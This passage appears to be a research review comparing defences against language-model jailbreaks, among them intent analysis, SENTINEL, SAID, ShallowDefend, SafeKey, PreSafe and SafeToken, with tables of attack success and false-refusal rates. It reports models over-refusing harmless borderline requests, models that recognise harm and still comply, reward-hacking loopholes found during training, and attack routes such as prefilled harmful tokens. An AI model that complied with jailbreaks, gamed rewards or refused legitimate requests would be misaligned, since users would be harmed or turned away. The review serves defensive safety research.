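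They found that the stated intentions often missed the hidden harm, and that the model sometimes answered in the attacker's tone despite the safety reminders. After they trained models on harmful examples, the models could correctly identify a harmful request under Intention Analysis and still produce a harmful answer. Their own solution is to train the model to state intentions.

General ability suffered in the smaller models. Llama's accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points on GSM8K and by 4.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was unchanged on GSM8K and rose by 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge. Yeo and colleagues also report more false refusals on XSTest, which they attribute to the repeated safety reminders. For example, some of the defences they tested led the model to refuse a harmless question about how to "smash" an exam, or to take "smash"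 to mean cheating.

In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) added 16 defences, one at a time, to an AI agent, a system in which the model can also use tools and memory. Intention Analysis reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 34.00% to 4.22%, one of the better results. But with Llama 3.1 8B writing the final answers, full or partial refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless requests rose from 20 (8.0%) to 81 (32.4%). On XSTest's roughly 200 plainly harmful requests, the defence prevented about four harmful answers. If a model is already good at refusing such requests, the defence helps little unless someone attacks the model, but it causes extra refusals in everyday use.

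*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the prompted method. It re-tested both versions on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 300 test cases for each attack. The averages below cover six attacks, and SENTINEL is the paper's own defence.

| Model | Intention Analysis, one turn | Intention Analysis, two turns | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
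| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.6% | 8.8% | 3.5% |

The two-turn version was slightly better than SENTINEL against the two simplest attacks. It did worst against long role-play prompts and prompts that mix harmful requests with harmless ones, where between 8.7% and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. These attacks succeed because the model has to read the attacker's text to analyse it, and that text can contain instructions that override the analysis. In one published example, the one-turn version skipped the analysis and the model began its response with "Sure".

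In another example, the model was asked for a post against vaccination. It began its first turn with the required words and correctly stated the user's intention, but then wrote the post. It refused in the second turn. Zhang and colleagues scored only the second turn, so they would have counted this as a success and missed the failure in the first. In practice, success depends on whether the operator's software hides the first turn from the user.

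### Inferring the intent from prompt and output

SENTINEL infers the user's intent from the parts of the prompt that most resemble the model's output, rather than asking the model what the user wants. Chen, Wang and colleagues observe that a jailbroken model's output has to be about the attacker's real request, however long the story around it, so those parts of the prompt should reveal the request.

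The software divides the prompt and the output so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. It represents each window by the average of the model's internal numbers for those tokens. It then gives a weight pᵢ to each prompt window xᵢ and a weight qⱼ to each output window yⱼ, with each set of weights summing to one, and looks for the weights that minimise

L = Σ pᵢqⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) − α × (Σ pᵢpₖ d(xᵢ, xₖ) + Σ qⱼqₘ d(yⱼ, yₘ))

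where d measures the difference in meaning between two windows and α is 0.25. The first sum is small when the weight falls on prompt and output windows with similar meanings. The other sums reward variety, which discourages the software from putting all the weight on a single pair.

Suppose a prompt has one window of story and one containing the request, and the output has one window about the request and one of filler. The two windows about the request differ by 0.2 and all other pairs by 1.5. Equal weights give L = 1.175 − 0.375 = 0.80. Putting all the weight on the two windows about the request gives L = 0.2, so the software would select those and drop the story.

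The software uses the weights to score every token. It then makes several shortened versions of the text by removing low-scoring tokens, keeps the two that differ most, and measures how strongly each points in the model's refusal direction. If the average exceeds a threshold set on harmless prompts, the software stops the response and adds a refusal. It checks every 10 tokens, at most ten times, so it covers about the first 100 tokens of the response.

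| Model | Attack success, before and after | False refusals, ordinary requests | False refusals, borderline requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4% → 2.4% | 0.9% → 3.1% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.4% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5% → 2.9% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

The attack figures are averages over seven attacks. The borderline requests come from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe SENTINEL's false-refusal rate as low, and it is lower than that of most rivals in their tests, one of which refused 67.9% of the borderline requests on Mistral. But SENTINEL still makes Llama 3 refuse four times as many of them, which is a considerable drawback. GSM8K scores fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. SENTINEL also needs access to the model's internal numbers,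 so operators can't add it to a model they reach only through a company's interface.

### Testing the intent on its own

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, keep the stated intention but move it out of the conversation. Their defence, Safety-Aware Intent Defense, has three steps:

1. The model summarises the user's goal in one sentence, ignoring stories, examples and formatting. Software splits prompts of more than 500 tokens into segments, and the model summarises each one.
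2. The software puts a short prefix in front of each summary and sends it to the model as a new request. The model writes up to 100 tokens.
3. If the model refuses any of these requests, the software rejects the original message. Otherwise the model answers the original message as if there were no defence.

In symbols, the software rejects the message if D = 1, where

D = Refuses(M(π + s₁)) or Refuses(M(π + s₂)) or … or Refuses(M(π + sₖ))

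Here s₁ to sₖ are the summaries and π is the prefix. The prefix is part of the request, unlike a prefilled refusal. For each model, Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose from 50 candidates the prefix that led to the most refusals of harmful requests without too many refusals of harmless ones. On Guanaco, "Can I" worked well, but longer phrases beginning "Could you explain" led to far fewer refusals of harmful requests, so the test is sensitive to small changes in wording.

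The summarising instruction doesn't mention safety, which should reduce false refusals. But the rule for combining the results increases them, because one refusal is enough to reject the message. If each summary of a harmless message had a 2% chance of causing a refusal, independently of the others, a message with five summaries would have a 9.6% chance of rejection (1 − 0.98⁵).

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared SAID with Intention Analysis under six attacks. A GPT judge rated harm from 1 to 5, where 1 is safe. The quality scores are averages on Just-Eval, and the last column gives the time per token relative to the undefended model.

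| Model | Defence | Harm | Quality | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 4.34 | 3.84 | 1.00 |
| | Intention Analysis | 1.06 | 3.33 | 2.21 |
| | SAID | 1.05 | 3.76 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 1.55 | 4.06 | 1.00 |
| | Intention Analysis | 1.00 | 2.41 | 2.31 |
| | SAID | 1.03 | 4.00 | 1.04 |
| Guanaco | None | 4.16 | 3.66 | 1.00 |
| | Intention Analysis | 2.26 | 3.28 | 2.40 |
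| | SAID | 1.27 | 3.39 | 1.24 |
| Vicuna-13B | None | 3.05 | 4.01 | 1.00 |
| | Intention Analysis | 1.00 | 3.61 | 1.96 |
| | SAID | 1.03 | 3.97 | 1.34 |

SAID and Intention Analysis were about equally safe on three models, and SAID was clearly safer on Guanaco. SAID also preserved more quality on all four. Llama 2's quality fell from 4.06 to 2.41 under Intention Analysis, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that its AlpacaEval win rate didn't change. As with SafeDecoding, a defence seems to do worse when researchers proposing a rival defence test it.

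SAID tested for false refusals on everyday instructions but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so its false-refusal rate on those is unknown. Reducing them to a bare summary could be especially risky, since a nurse's question about fatal doses might lose the context that made it reasonable. The four models tested all date from 2023.

### Inside the reply or outside it

Other defences move the analysis out of the reply. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) uses the same opening phrase in a separate step for models that read images. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) puts an intent analyser in front of the main model. The analyser reads the whole conversation, takes several votes on whether the user's intent is malicious, and returns a refusal if it decides it is.

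On present evidence, intent analysis works better as a separate step than as part of the reply, mainly because it harms ordinary answers less. When SAID finds nothing wrong, the model answers the original message with no safety instructions or stated intention in its context. With Intention Analysis, every answer comes after a paragraph about safety, ethics and legality. A separate step also keeps any harmful text the analysis produces away from the user, and lets the model judge a plain sentence without the jailbreak around it.

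One model can state the user's intention for another model to use when answering. When Zhang and colleagues had Vicuna-7B write the intentions for Vicuna-13B, attack success stayed below 2% on both sets of jailbreaks they tried. Yeo and colleagues took jailbreaks that had already worked and gave intentions written by their specially trained models to models without that training. The added intentions stopped nearly all of the jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini and many on Llama, but fewer on Qwen. An accurate intention from another model can therefore help, provided the answering model tends to refuse when a harmful intention is stated.

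One advantage of putting the analysis inside the reply is that the defence can still work when the analysis is wrong. Intention Analysis still has a safety instruction in its second turn, which probably explains why it tolerated random intentions so well. If SAID's summary misses the harm, the model receives the full jailbreak with only its own training to protect it. An operator could add a safety instruction to SAID, but that would bring back some of the false refusals.

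The case for moving the analysis outside is also weaker than the tables suggest. The comparisons come from the papers that introduced SAID and SENTINEL, and both defences differ from Intention Analysis in much more than where the analysis takes place. SENTINEL's results on borderline requests show that an external check can cause many false refusals too. A fairer test would use the same statement of intent, written by the same model, and change only whether the answering model sees it.

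## Training a model to assess a request before it replies

Intention Analysis depends on the model following an instruction about how to begin its reply, and a jailbreak can override that instruction. Training can instead make the model begin this way without being instructed. *ShallowDefend*, which researchers at the University of California, Davis and Microsoft published in 2026, does this for multi-turn conversations, where an attacker can spread a harmful request over messages that each look innocent. Models comply with a request spread out this way far more often than when it is made directly.

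### Intent, decision, reply

A system prompt instructs the model to begin every turn with one line about the user's underlying intent and whether helping could cause real harm. A second line gives a decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, and the reply has to match it. One version adds a third option, SAFE-REDIRECT, which lets the model steer away from harm without refusing outright. Unlike POSD's definitions, this format makes the model state its decision in one word before it replies.

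The training conversations follow fixed scripts. Half of them use five kinds of multi-turn attack to pursue AdvBench requests, and the other half are ordinary conversations of similar length and form. The model answers each scripted message in turn, but only its last answer earns a reward, because that is where the attacker finally asks for the harmful material. In the simpler version of the training, a rule sets the reward:

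R = 1 if the decision is correct and the reply is not empty; otherwise R = 0

The designers know which conversations are attacks, so they can apply the rule without a judge. In the other version, a classifier rewards safe replies, and replies to harmless requests must also be helpful.

The model attempts each conversation 16 times, and the training algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others:

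A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If 12 of the 16 attempts reach the correct decision, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that conversation.

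The designers had to close two loopholes. Without the condition about empty replies, a model could earn full marks by writing REFUSE and stopping. When the length limit applied to the whole conversation, the model learned to pad its answers to the easy early messages until it had no room left to answer the hard last one, so the designers limited each turn to 2,048 tokens.

### Safer conversations, more false refusals

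*ShallowDefend* reports results for two models on 3,738 conversations, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The first column of figures in the table is an average over five test sets, and the second covers only the hardest set, which consists of jailbreaks written by people. XSB, like XSTest, consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each model, the table shows the rival with the lowest average attack success among six methods trained on the same data.

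| Model | Version | Attack success, average | Attack success, human-written | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 40.1% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| | Prompt only | 33.7% | 55.7% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| | Trained, rule | 9.6% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| | Trained, classifier | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| | Best rival (X-Boundary) | 13.7% | 48.0% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
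| Qwen3 8B | Original | 53.9% | 77.7% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | Prompt only | 28.2% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| | Trained, rule | 6.6% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| | Trained, classifier | 12.4% | 36.9% | 16.8% | 42.6% |
| | Best rival (MUSE-D) | 14.3% | 38.5% | 20.4% | 40.9% |

Training accounts for most of the improvement on Llama and nearly half of it on Qwen3. The prompt may help Qwen3 more because that model also writes a chain of thought before the intent line. Human-written jailbreaks still succeed between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. All the test attacks were fixed scripts that could not react to the model's answers.

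The method beats its rivals on average, but its lead varies. On Qwen3, the classifier-trained version roughly ties with MUSE-D, and the rule-trained version's lead over MTSA on human-written jailbreaks is small enough to be due to chance. Scores from five other judges broadly confirmed the rule-trained version's lead on Qwen3. The paper describes all five judges as held out from training, but one of them, the HarmBench classifier, supplied the reward for the classifier-trained version.

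The paper's claim of a modest loss in helpfulness is hard to accept for false refusals. With the rule-based reward, Llama wrongly refused 185 of XSB's 340 harmless requests, up from 102, and the rise on Qwen3 was even larger. Llama with X-Boundary refused about as many, so the problem isn't unique to writing a decision first, but a public chatbot with such a rate would turn away many legitimate users.

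The average score on six tests of general ability, including MMLU and GSM8K, changed by at most 0.6 points. However, these tests bypass the chat format and use the model for plain text completion, so it never writes an assessment. That is why the untrained model scores exactly the same with and without the prompt. The results show that training did little damage to the model's underlying knowledge and skills, but not whether writing an assessment disrupts the answer that follows.

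On MT-Bench, which tests the model in conversation, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule and to 5.21 with the classifier. Qwen3's score rose from 6.08 to 7.36 with the rule and to 6.96 with the classifier, but the prompt alone raised it to at least 7.20.

### The decision matters more than the explanation

The designers also trained versions of Llama with only one of the two opening lines. With only the assessment, safety fell on every test set, and the model did worse than the original Llama on human-written jailbreaks. With only the decision, safety fell much less, but false refusals increased. The assessment therefore seems mainly to help the model apply the decision to the right requests.

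This result is a reason to doubt defences that only explain a request. A model can describe a harmful intent accurately and then help anyway, as some did under Intention Analysis. Here, even training a model to assess requests did not protect it when no decision followed the assessment. The second version of POSD's prompt adds a true/false verdict, which may therefore contribute more to its effect than the definitions do. The test covered one small model and only the classifier-based reward, so it can't show whether the same is true of stronger models.

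Another variant trained the model only on the tokens up to the decision, not on the reply itself. Llama still became much safer, with moderately more false refusals. This suggests that the decision affects the reply, rather than just labelling a reply that was already determined.

### Where training changes the predictions

ShallowDefend's designers tested whether the effect of their training was also shallow. They measured the token-by-token KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained one with the same system prompt, giving both the same attack conversations and final response.

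The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near where the decision usually comes, and then faded. The designers conclude that training moved the model's safety behaviour from the first word of a refusal to the assessment and decision.

The measurement is indirect because the shared response came from the original model without the special prompt, so it was an ordinary answer with no intent line and no decision. The decision point marked on the curve comes from other responses, which the models wrote themselves, so at that point in the test both models were processing the middle of an ordinary answer. The peak may mean that the trained model was still predicting a decision at about that distance from the start. Measuring the divergence on responses that contain an assessment and a decision would test the claim better.

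### Overwriting the decision

A curve of this kind can show where two models differ, but not whether the difference affects the reply. To test that, the designers took the final turn of 104 attack conversations held out of training, replaced everything the model would have written before its reply with a standard text ending in a decision they chose, and let the model write only the reply.

The untrained models always replied safely when the inserted decision was REFUSE, but their safety fell sharply when it was COMPLY. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the inserted text must have caused the difference. A correlation between decisions and replies would be weaker evidence, because both could simply reflect the model's view of the request. But the inserted text replaced the assessment as well as the decision, so the decision alone may not account for the whole difference. The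 experiment also doesn't test whether the models can recognise harm, because a forced REFUSE would presumably block harmless requests too.

When the designers forced COMPLY, the trained models remained much safer than the untrained models, and the rule-trained Llama was almost as safe as when it made its own decision. Training had evidently made the reply itself more resistant, even though the rule never examined the reply's content. The paper calls the decision a causal control point. This describes the untrained models well but fits the trained Llama less well, because the decision only partly controls its reply, which is an advantage for safety.

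The same tests also reveal a weakness. If the decision strongly influences the reply, a mistaken or forged decision can too, and only the extra resistance from training protects against this. To test how far the protection extended, the designers forced REFUSE and then inserted the first few tokens of a real harmful reply. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost its safety gradually as the inserted text grew longer, but the trained Qwen3 was only slightly more resistant than the untrained one. To exploit this, an attacker would need to write part of the model's response, which is possible with open-weight models.

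Random sampling is a less serious threat. The designers sampled 12 responses to each of 104 plain harmful requests, varying the temperature and other decoding settings. When the untrained Llama switched from REFUSE to COMPLY by chance, about two-thirds of the resulting replies were harmful. The trained models almost never made that switch.

### Reasoning from rules

A two-line assessment gives a model little room to work out what a disguised request means. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, train models that already write a long chain of thought to use it for reasoning about safety rules. They did not want to prescribe the steps, because a model that misses the harm at a fixed step may never return to it. Instead, the model generates its own training examples:

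1. The model receives a request with five safety rules and five general rules, such as being informative and helpful. Software often starts its reasoning with a flawed fragment, taken from what the original model wrote without the rules, and the model has to continue from there.
2. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that the earlier reasoning may contain errors.
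3. A classifier discards harmful requests that the model still answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The original model then trains on the remaining examples, and the resulting model generates the examples for the next round.

For a request x, a flawed fragment f, the reasoning z that follows and the final response y, the training loss is

L = −log P(z, y | x, f)

This formula leaves out the rules. The model is given them when it generates examples but not when it trains on those examples, so it has to learn to apply the rules from memory. The fragment of bad reasoning appears only as context, so the model learns to recover from it without learning to produce it.

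After two rounds of training with 5,000 safety examples and 1,000 general ones, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 78.1% to 6.4% on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 79.2% to 4.2% on Qwen3 14B. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, achieved most of this reduction, lowering the rate to about 16% on both models. The largest further gain from training was against an attack that encrypts the request and embeds it in code, which succeeded on Qwen3 49.7% of the time with the prompt and 5.2% after training.

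General ability hardly changed. The average over four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning fell by 0.5 points for the DeepSeek model and stayed level for Qwen3. False refusals on XSTest fell slightly for the DeepSeek model, from 10.4% to 9.6%, but rose from 4.4% to 12.8% for Qwen3. Leaving out the general rules increased the average false-refusal rate on two test sets by more than four points for both models and did not improve safety, so the rules' reminders to be helpful do not seem to make the models less safe.

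### Drafting an answer in order to check it

To assess the earlier story about a forged prescription, a model has to find the request inside the fiction. If it starts to plan an answer instead, it soon has to mention forgery. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarises the answer it would give in one to five sentences, even if that answer would be harmful. It then checks the summary against safety policies and either answers or refuses. The operator's software hides everything before the final response.

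The training set has about 80,000 examples and includes harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Ordinary models refuse to write harmful drafts, so Cao and colleagues used an uncensored one. They kept harmful requests only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the resulting answers unsafe. A second model shortened the answers, and a third wrote an analysis of which policy each summary broke. Training on as few as 500 examples gave much of the benefit.

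On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and seven attacks, fell from 34.7% to 4.2% as measured by the HarmBench classifier, and from 49.9% to 9.5% as measured by Llama Guard. The defence was weakest against an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt in response to the defended model's answers. That attack still succeeded 30% of the time, as measured by Llama Guard. False refusals on XSTest fell from 6.4% to 2.8%. The average score on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell by 2.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 points on Qwen 2.5 7B.

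The draft and check increased Qwen 2.5's time on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 58 seconds to 77. An adaptive version that skips the check for ordinary questions took 62 seconds. The trained model was much faster than the original on harmful requests because its refusals were short.

Hidden drafts also create a risk that an assessment doesn't, since they may contain the material that the final response withholds. If the software fails to hide them, the refusal is pointless. Cao and colleagues therefore trained another version using reinforcement learning that rewarded safe drafts as well as safe final answers. Its drafts were almost always safe, and its average rate of harmful answers on Llama was 0.4%, measured with the HarmBench classifier.

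### Assessing first or drafting first

The published results can't be used to rank the three methods. ShallowDefend was tested on conversations of several turns and the other two on single prompts, and STAR-S used larger models with a long chain of thought. The best comparison comes from Cao and colleagues, who trained a second model on the requests from their own training set. Its training examples began with a safety analysis of the request and included no draft. This was their simplified version of Deliberative Alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. They then tested both models on the same jailbreak prompts, based on 313 harmful requests.

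| Test | Assess the request first | Draft, then check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, prompts rewritten by another model | 15.3% | 10.2% |
| Attack success, requests with a false pretext | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| False refusals, OKTest | 12.3% | 11.3% |

Drafting did at least as well on every test, but the differences are small. The largest is 32 harmful answers with drafting against 48, or about 1.9 standard errors treating the two samples as independent. Llama Guard judged the answers and had also selected the harmful answers used for the training drafts, so the drafting model may have learned a notion of harm closer to Llama Guard's. As with SafeDecoding and Intention Analysis, researchers with a rival method ran the tests.

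A draft answer can evidently reveal harm that the prompt conceals, at least to a separate safety classifier. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) had very small models draft answers to a prompt and gave the drafts to such a classifier. This reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with the same classifier reading only the prompt, although the effect varied greatly. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%.

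The model that drafts first can still fail to recognise the harm in its draft. On the rewritten prompts, it wrote a harmful summary and then judged it safe in 25 of the 313 cases (8.0%). If all 25 led to harmful answers, they would account for most of its 32 failures. Cao and colleagues point out that some of these summaries might look safe to a person too. In one example, the rewritten prompt disguised a request about a bomb as a plan for strengthening a container in a survival story, and the summary kept the disguise.

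Answer-Then-Check is supposed to work because the draft exposes the harm, but the version trained with reinforcement learning is the safest of all, and its drafts contain almost nothing harmful. It must usually respond to the danger before or while it writes the draft. That makes it closer to a model that assesses the request first, so its success isn't evidence that drafting helps. Nobody has trained an assessment-first model with the same rewards to see whether it would do equally well.

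The choice of harmless training examples probably affects false refusals more than the order of the steps does. On Llama 3.1 8B, the false refusal rate on XSTest doubled under ShallowDefend and more than halved under Answer-Then-Check, each relative to the original model in the same paper. Cao and colleagues' assessment-first model had the same 2.8% rate as their drafting model, which weakens the case that drafting made the difference. Both of their models were trained on tens of thousands of harmless requests, many of which resembled jailbreaks. ShallowDefend's harmless examples were ordinary conversations, which gave the model little practice with innocent questions that sound dangerous.

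## Early safety judgements in models that reason at length

ShallowDefend's one-word decision comes just before the reply, but a judgement made at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought must still affect a reply that often comes thousands of tokens later. Three recent methods strengthen the judgement at or near the start. Other researchers find that reasoning models often recognise a danger early and then help anyway, which would limit what such methods can achieve.

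Most of the experiments use R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B, small open models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. (The numbers are billions of parameters.) Several experiments share the same two test sets. StrongREJECT has 313 plainly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak is a large collection of jailbreak prompts from which researchers often use 250.

### SafeKey and the key sentence

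*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that reason at length usually begin by restating the request in their own words. The next sentence, which the paper calls the key sentence, tends to show whether the model will answer or refuse. "First, I need to think about" usually leads to an answer, and "Hmm, this is concerning" to a refusal. The researchers checked 30 responses per model by hand and found a key sentence in 86.7% of R1-8B's responses and in all of those from a safety-trained version. R1-8B sometimes considered safety at the start and still answered.

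They then took 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks of the safety-trained version and asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It judged 80.4% of the requests unsafe, so the model had often written enough to recognise the request as harmful but had not acted on it. All 148 requests were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would also judge harmless requests unsafe from their restatements.

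SafeKey begins with ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning about safety, plus 915 harmless ones. For the last 40% of training it adds two objectives. In one, two small classifiers predict whether the request is harmful. The first reads the model's average internal numbers for the request and the restatement together, the second only those for the restatement. Their errors adjust the model as well as the classifiers, so its internal numbers come to separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly. The other objective hides the request and makes the model predict the key sentence from its restatement alone. The total loss is

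L = L(text) + 0.2 × L(classifiers) + 0.2 × L(hidden request)

and the classifiers are no longer needed once training ends.

| Model | Version | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Multi-turn attacks | False refusals, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Original | 37.4% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 5.6% | 66.9% |
| | Fine-tuning only | 2.9% | 42.0% | 44.8% | 22.8% | 68.2% |
| | SafeKey | 0.3% | 22.4% | 37.8% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
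| R1-8B | Original | 26.5% | 72.8% | 42.7% | 3.2% | 66.7% |
| | Fine-tuning only | 0.6% | 27.6% | 48.3% | 17.4% | 69.1% |
| | SafeKey | 0.0% | 18.0% | 39.9% | 21.8% | 67.1% |
| R1-14B | Original | 13.7% | 56.4% | 37.1% | 2.6% | 80.2% |
| | Fine-tuning only | 0.0% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 12.6% | 79.5% |
| | SafeKey | 0.0% | 10.8% | 30.8% | 16.8% | 80.6% |

The first three columns of results count only responses that GPT-4o gave the highest harm score. General ability is the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Fine-tuning alone nearly eliminates harmful answers to plain requests, so SafeKey mainly adds protection against jailbreaks. It hardly helps against multi-turn attacks, and it makes false refusals five to seven times as common as in the original models. Zhou and colleagues say that borderline requests are rare in practice.

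The classifiers produced most of the benefit. On their own, they cut the average harmful rate over six test sets by 6.0 to 7.1 percentage points compared with fine-tuning alone. Hiding the request cut the rate by 0.8 to 3.4 points on its own, and by less than one point when added to the classifiers. SafeKey therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the request, and less by teaching the model to use its own restatement of the request.

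*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) independently tested SafeKey on newer reasoning models with harder test sets, and the results were worse. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 86.9% to 56.3%, but false refusals rose from 6.0% to 28.0%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attack success rose from 26.5% to 71.0%. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest attack success of the four models before SafeKey, and training it on another model's reasoning may have damaged the safety behaviour it already had.

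### Deciding before the chain of thought

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. R1-7B gave harmful answers to 70.9% of StrongREJECT prompts with reasoning on and 3.1% with it off. On their WildJailbreak prompts, the rates were 79.6% and 24.8%. Switching reasoning off also lowered the model's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 19.3%, so it is not a practical defence.

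Their method, PreSafe, tries to give the reasoning model the decisions that a model makes without reasoning:

1. R1-7B with its reasoning off, together with DeepSeek-V3, responds to a set of requests. The researchers label each request 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if it isn't.
2. A small language model, BERT, learns to predict these labels. It then gives every training request a refusal probability, p′.
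3. During fine-tuning, a temporary classifier reads the reasoning model's internal numbers for the request, before any reasoning, and produces its own probability, p. Training brings p closer to p′.

The loss for the third step is

L(decision) = −[p′ × ln(p) + (1 − p′) × ln(1 − p)]

If BERT gives a request a refusal probability of 0.9 and the temporary classifier gives it 0.2, the loss is 1.47. If both give 0.9, the loss is 0.33. PreSafe adds half of this loss to the ordinary text loss, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests with no chain of thought and to reason as usual about harmless ones. The training set has about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, all generated with GPT-5. Many of the harmful ones use pretexts such as fiction or research.

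Chen and colleagues tested PreSafe on six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Without PreSafe, three sets of ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench succeeded between 26.2% and 88.7% of the time. PreSafe reduced every rate to 6.1% or less. On StrongREJECT, it reduced harmful answers from between 26.0% and 67.0% to between 2.9% and 7.1%. PreSafe was less effective on WildJailbreak, where 14.0% to 24.8% of prompts still succeeded. On R1-7B, fine-tuning without the decision loss reduced WildJailbreak successes only from 64.4% to 53.6%, whereas the full method reduced them to 18.8%.

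Reasoning scores held up well. For the three R1 models, they changed by less than one point on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and rose by 2 to 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. AIME scores rose or fell by 4 to 7 points. False refusals are harder to assess because the paper measures them only on everyday instructions, of which PreSafe models refused 7.0% to 13.8%. These rates are high for requests that don't sound dangerous, although two of the original models refused at least as many.

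PreSafe largely avoids the question of whether an early judgement holds through long reasoning. When it works as intended on a harmful request, the model refuses immediately, with no chain of thought that could reverse the judgement.

### SafeToken and the first token of reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, locate the failure at a single position. They took three reasoning models and compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family, measuring how strongly the internal numbers pointed in a refusal direction at each token. While the models read a harmful request, the strengths were fairly similar. At the first generated token, the chat model's stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped sharply. They call this Onset Refusal Collapse and measure it as

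R = (G₀ − G₋₁) / M

where G₋₁ is the gap between the two models just before the first generated token, G₀ is the gap at that token, and M is the average size of the four strengths involved. If the chat model goes from 4 to 5 and the reasoning model from 3 to 1, the gap grows from 1 to 4, M is 3.25, and R is 92%. Over 100 harmful prompts, the average was 189% for R1-8B and 100% for R1-14B but only 20% for R1-7B.

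Refusal strength probably collapses at the first token because reasoning models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. R1-8B shows the same drop for harmless requests, so the collapse isn't specific to harmful ones. The opening still affects what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to start with the single token "Safety", harmful answers to StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for R1-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-8B. An eight-token phrase about thinking of safety first was slightly less effective.

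No ordinary word is likely to be the best possible opening, so SafeToken learns one. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up before doing anything else. SafeToken adds an artificial token at the start of the response, starts it with the embedding of "Safety", and adjusts only those numbers (3,584 or 4,096, depending on the model). It trains them with the ordinary text loss on 1,000 examples built in the same way as STAR-1, which takes minutes on one processor.

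| Model | Version | StrongREJECT | Automatic search attack | WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Original | 49.2% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 13.2% | 63.5% | 78.4% | 52.0% |
| | SafeToken | 4.8% | 16.0% | 24.9% | 37.2% | 61.6% | 82.0% | 51.0% |
| R1-8B | Original | 37.3% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 5.2% | 69.9% | 75.2% | 46.0% |
| | SafeToken | 2.2% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 11.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% | 42.9% |
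| Qwen3-8B | Original | 5.8% | 43.5% | 39.8% | 1.6% | 82.8% | 79.6% | 53.5% |
| | SafeToken | 0.0% | 8.3% | 16.4% | 11.2% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 46.0% |

When an artificial token trained in the same way was placed before the user's prompt instead, R1-8B gave harmful answers to 41.9% of StrongREJECT, slightly more than with no defence. This suggests that safety information works better at the start of the response, though a token before the prompt might need different training settings.

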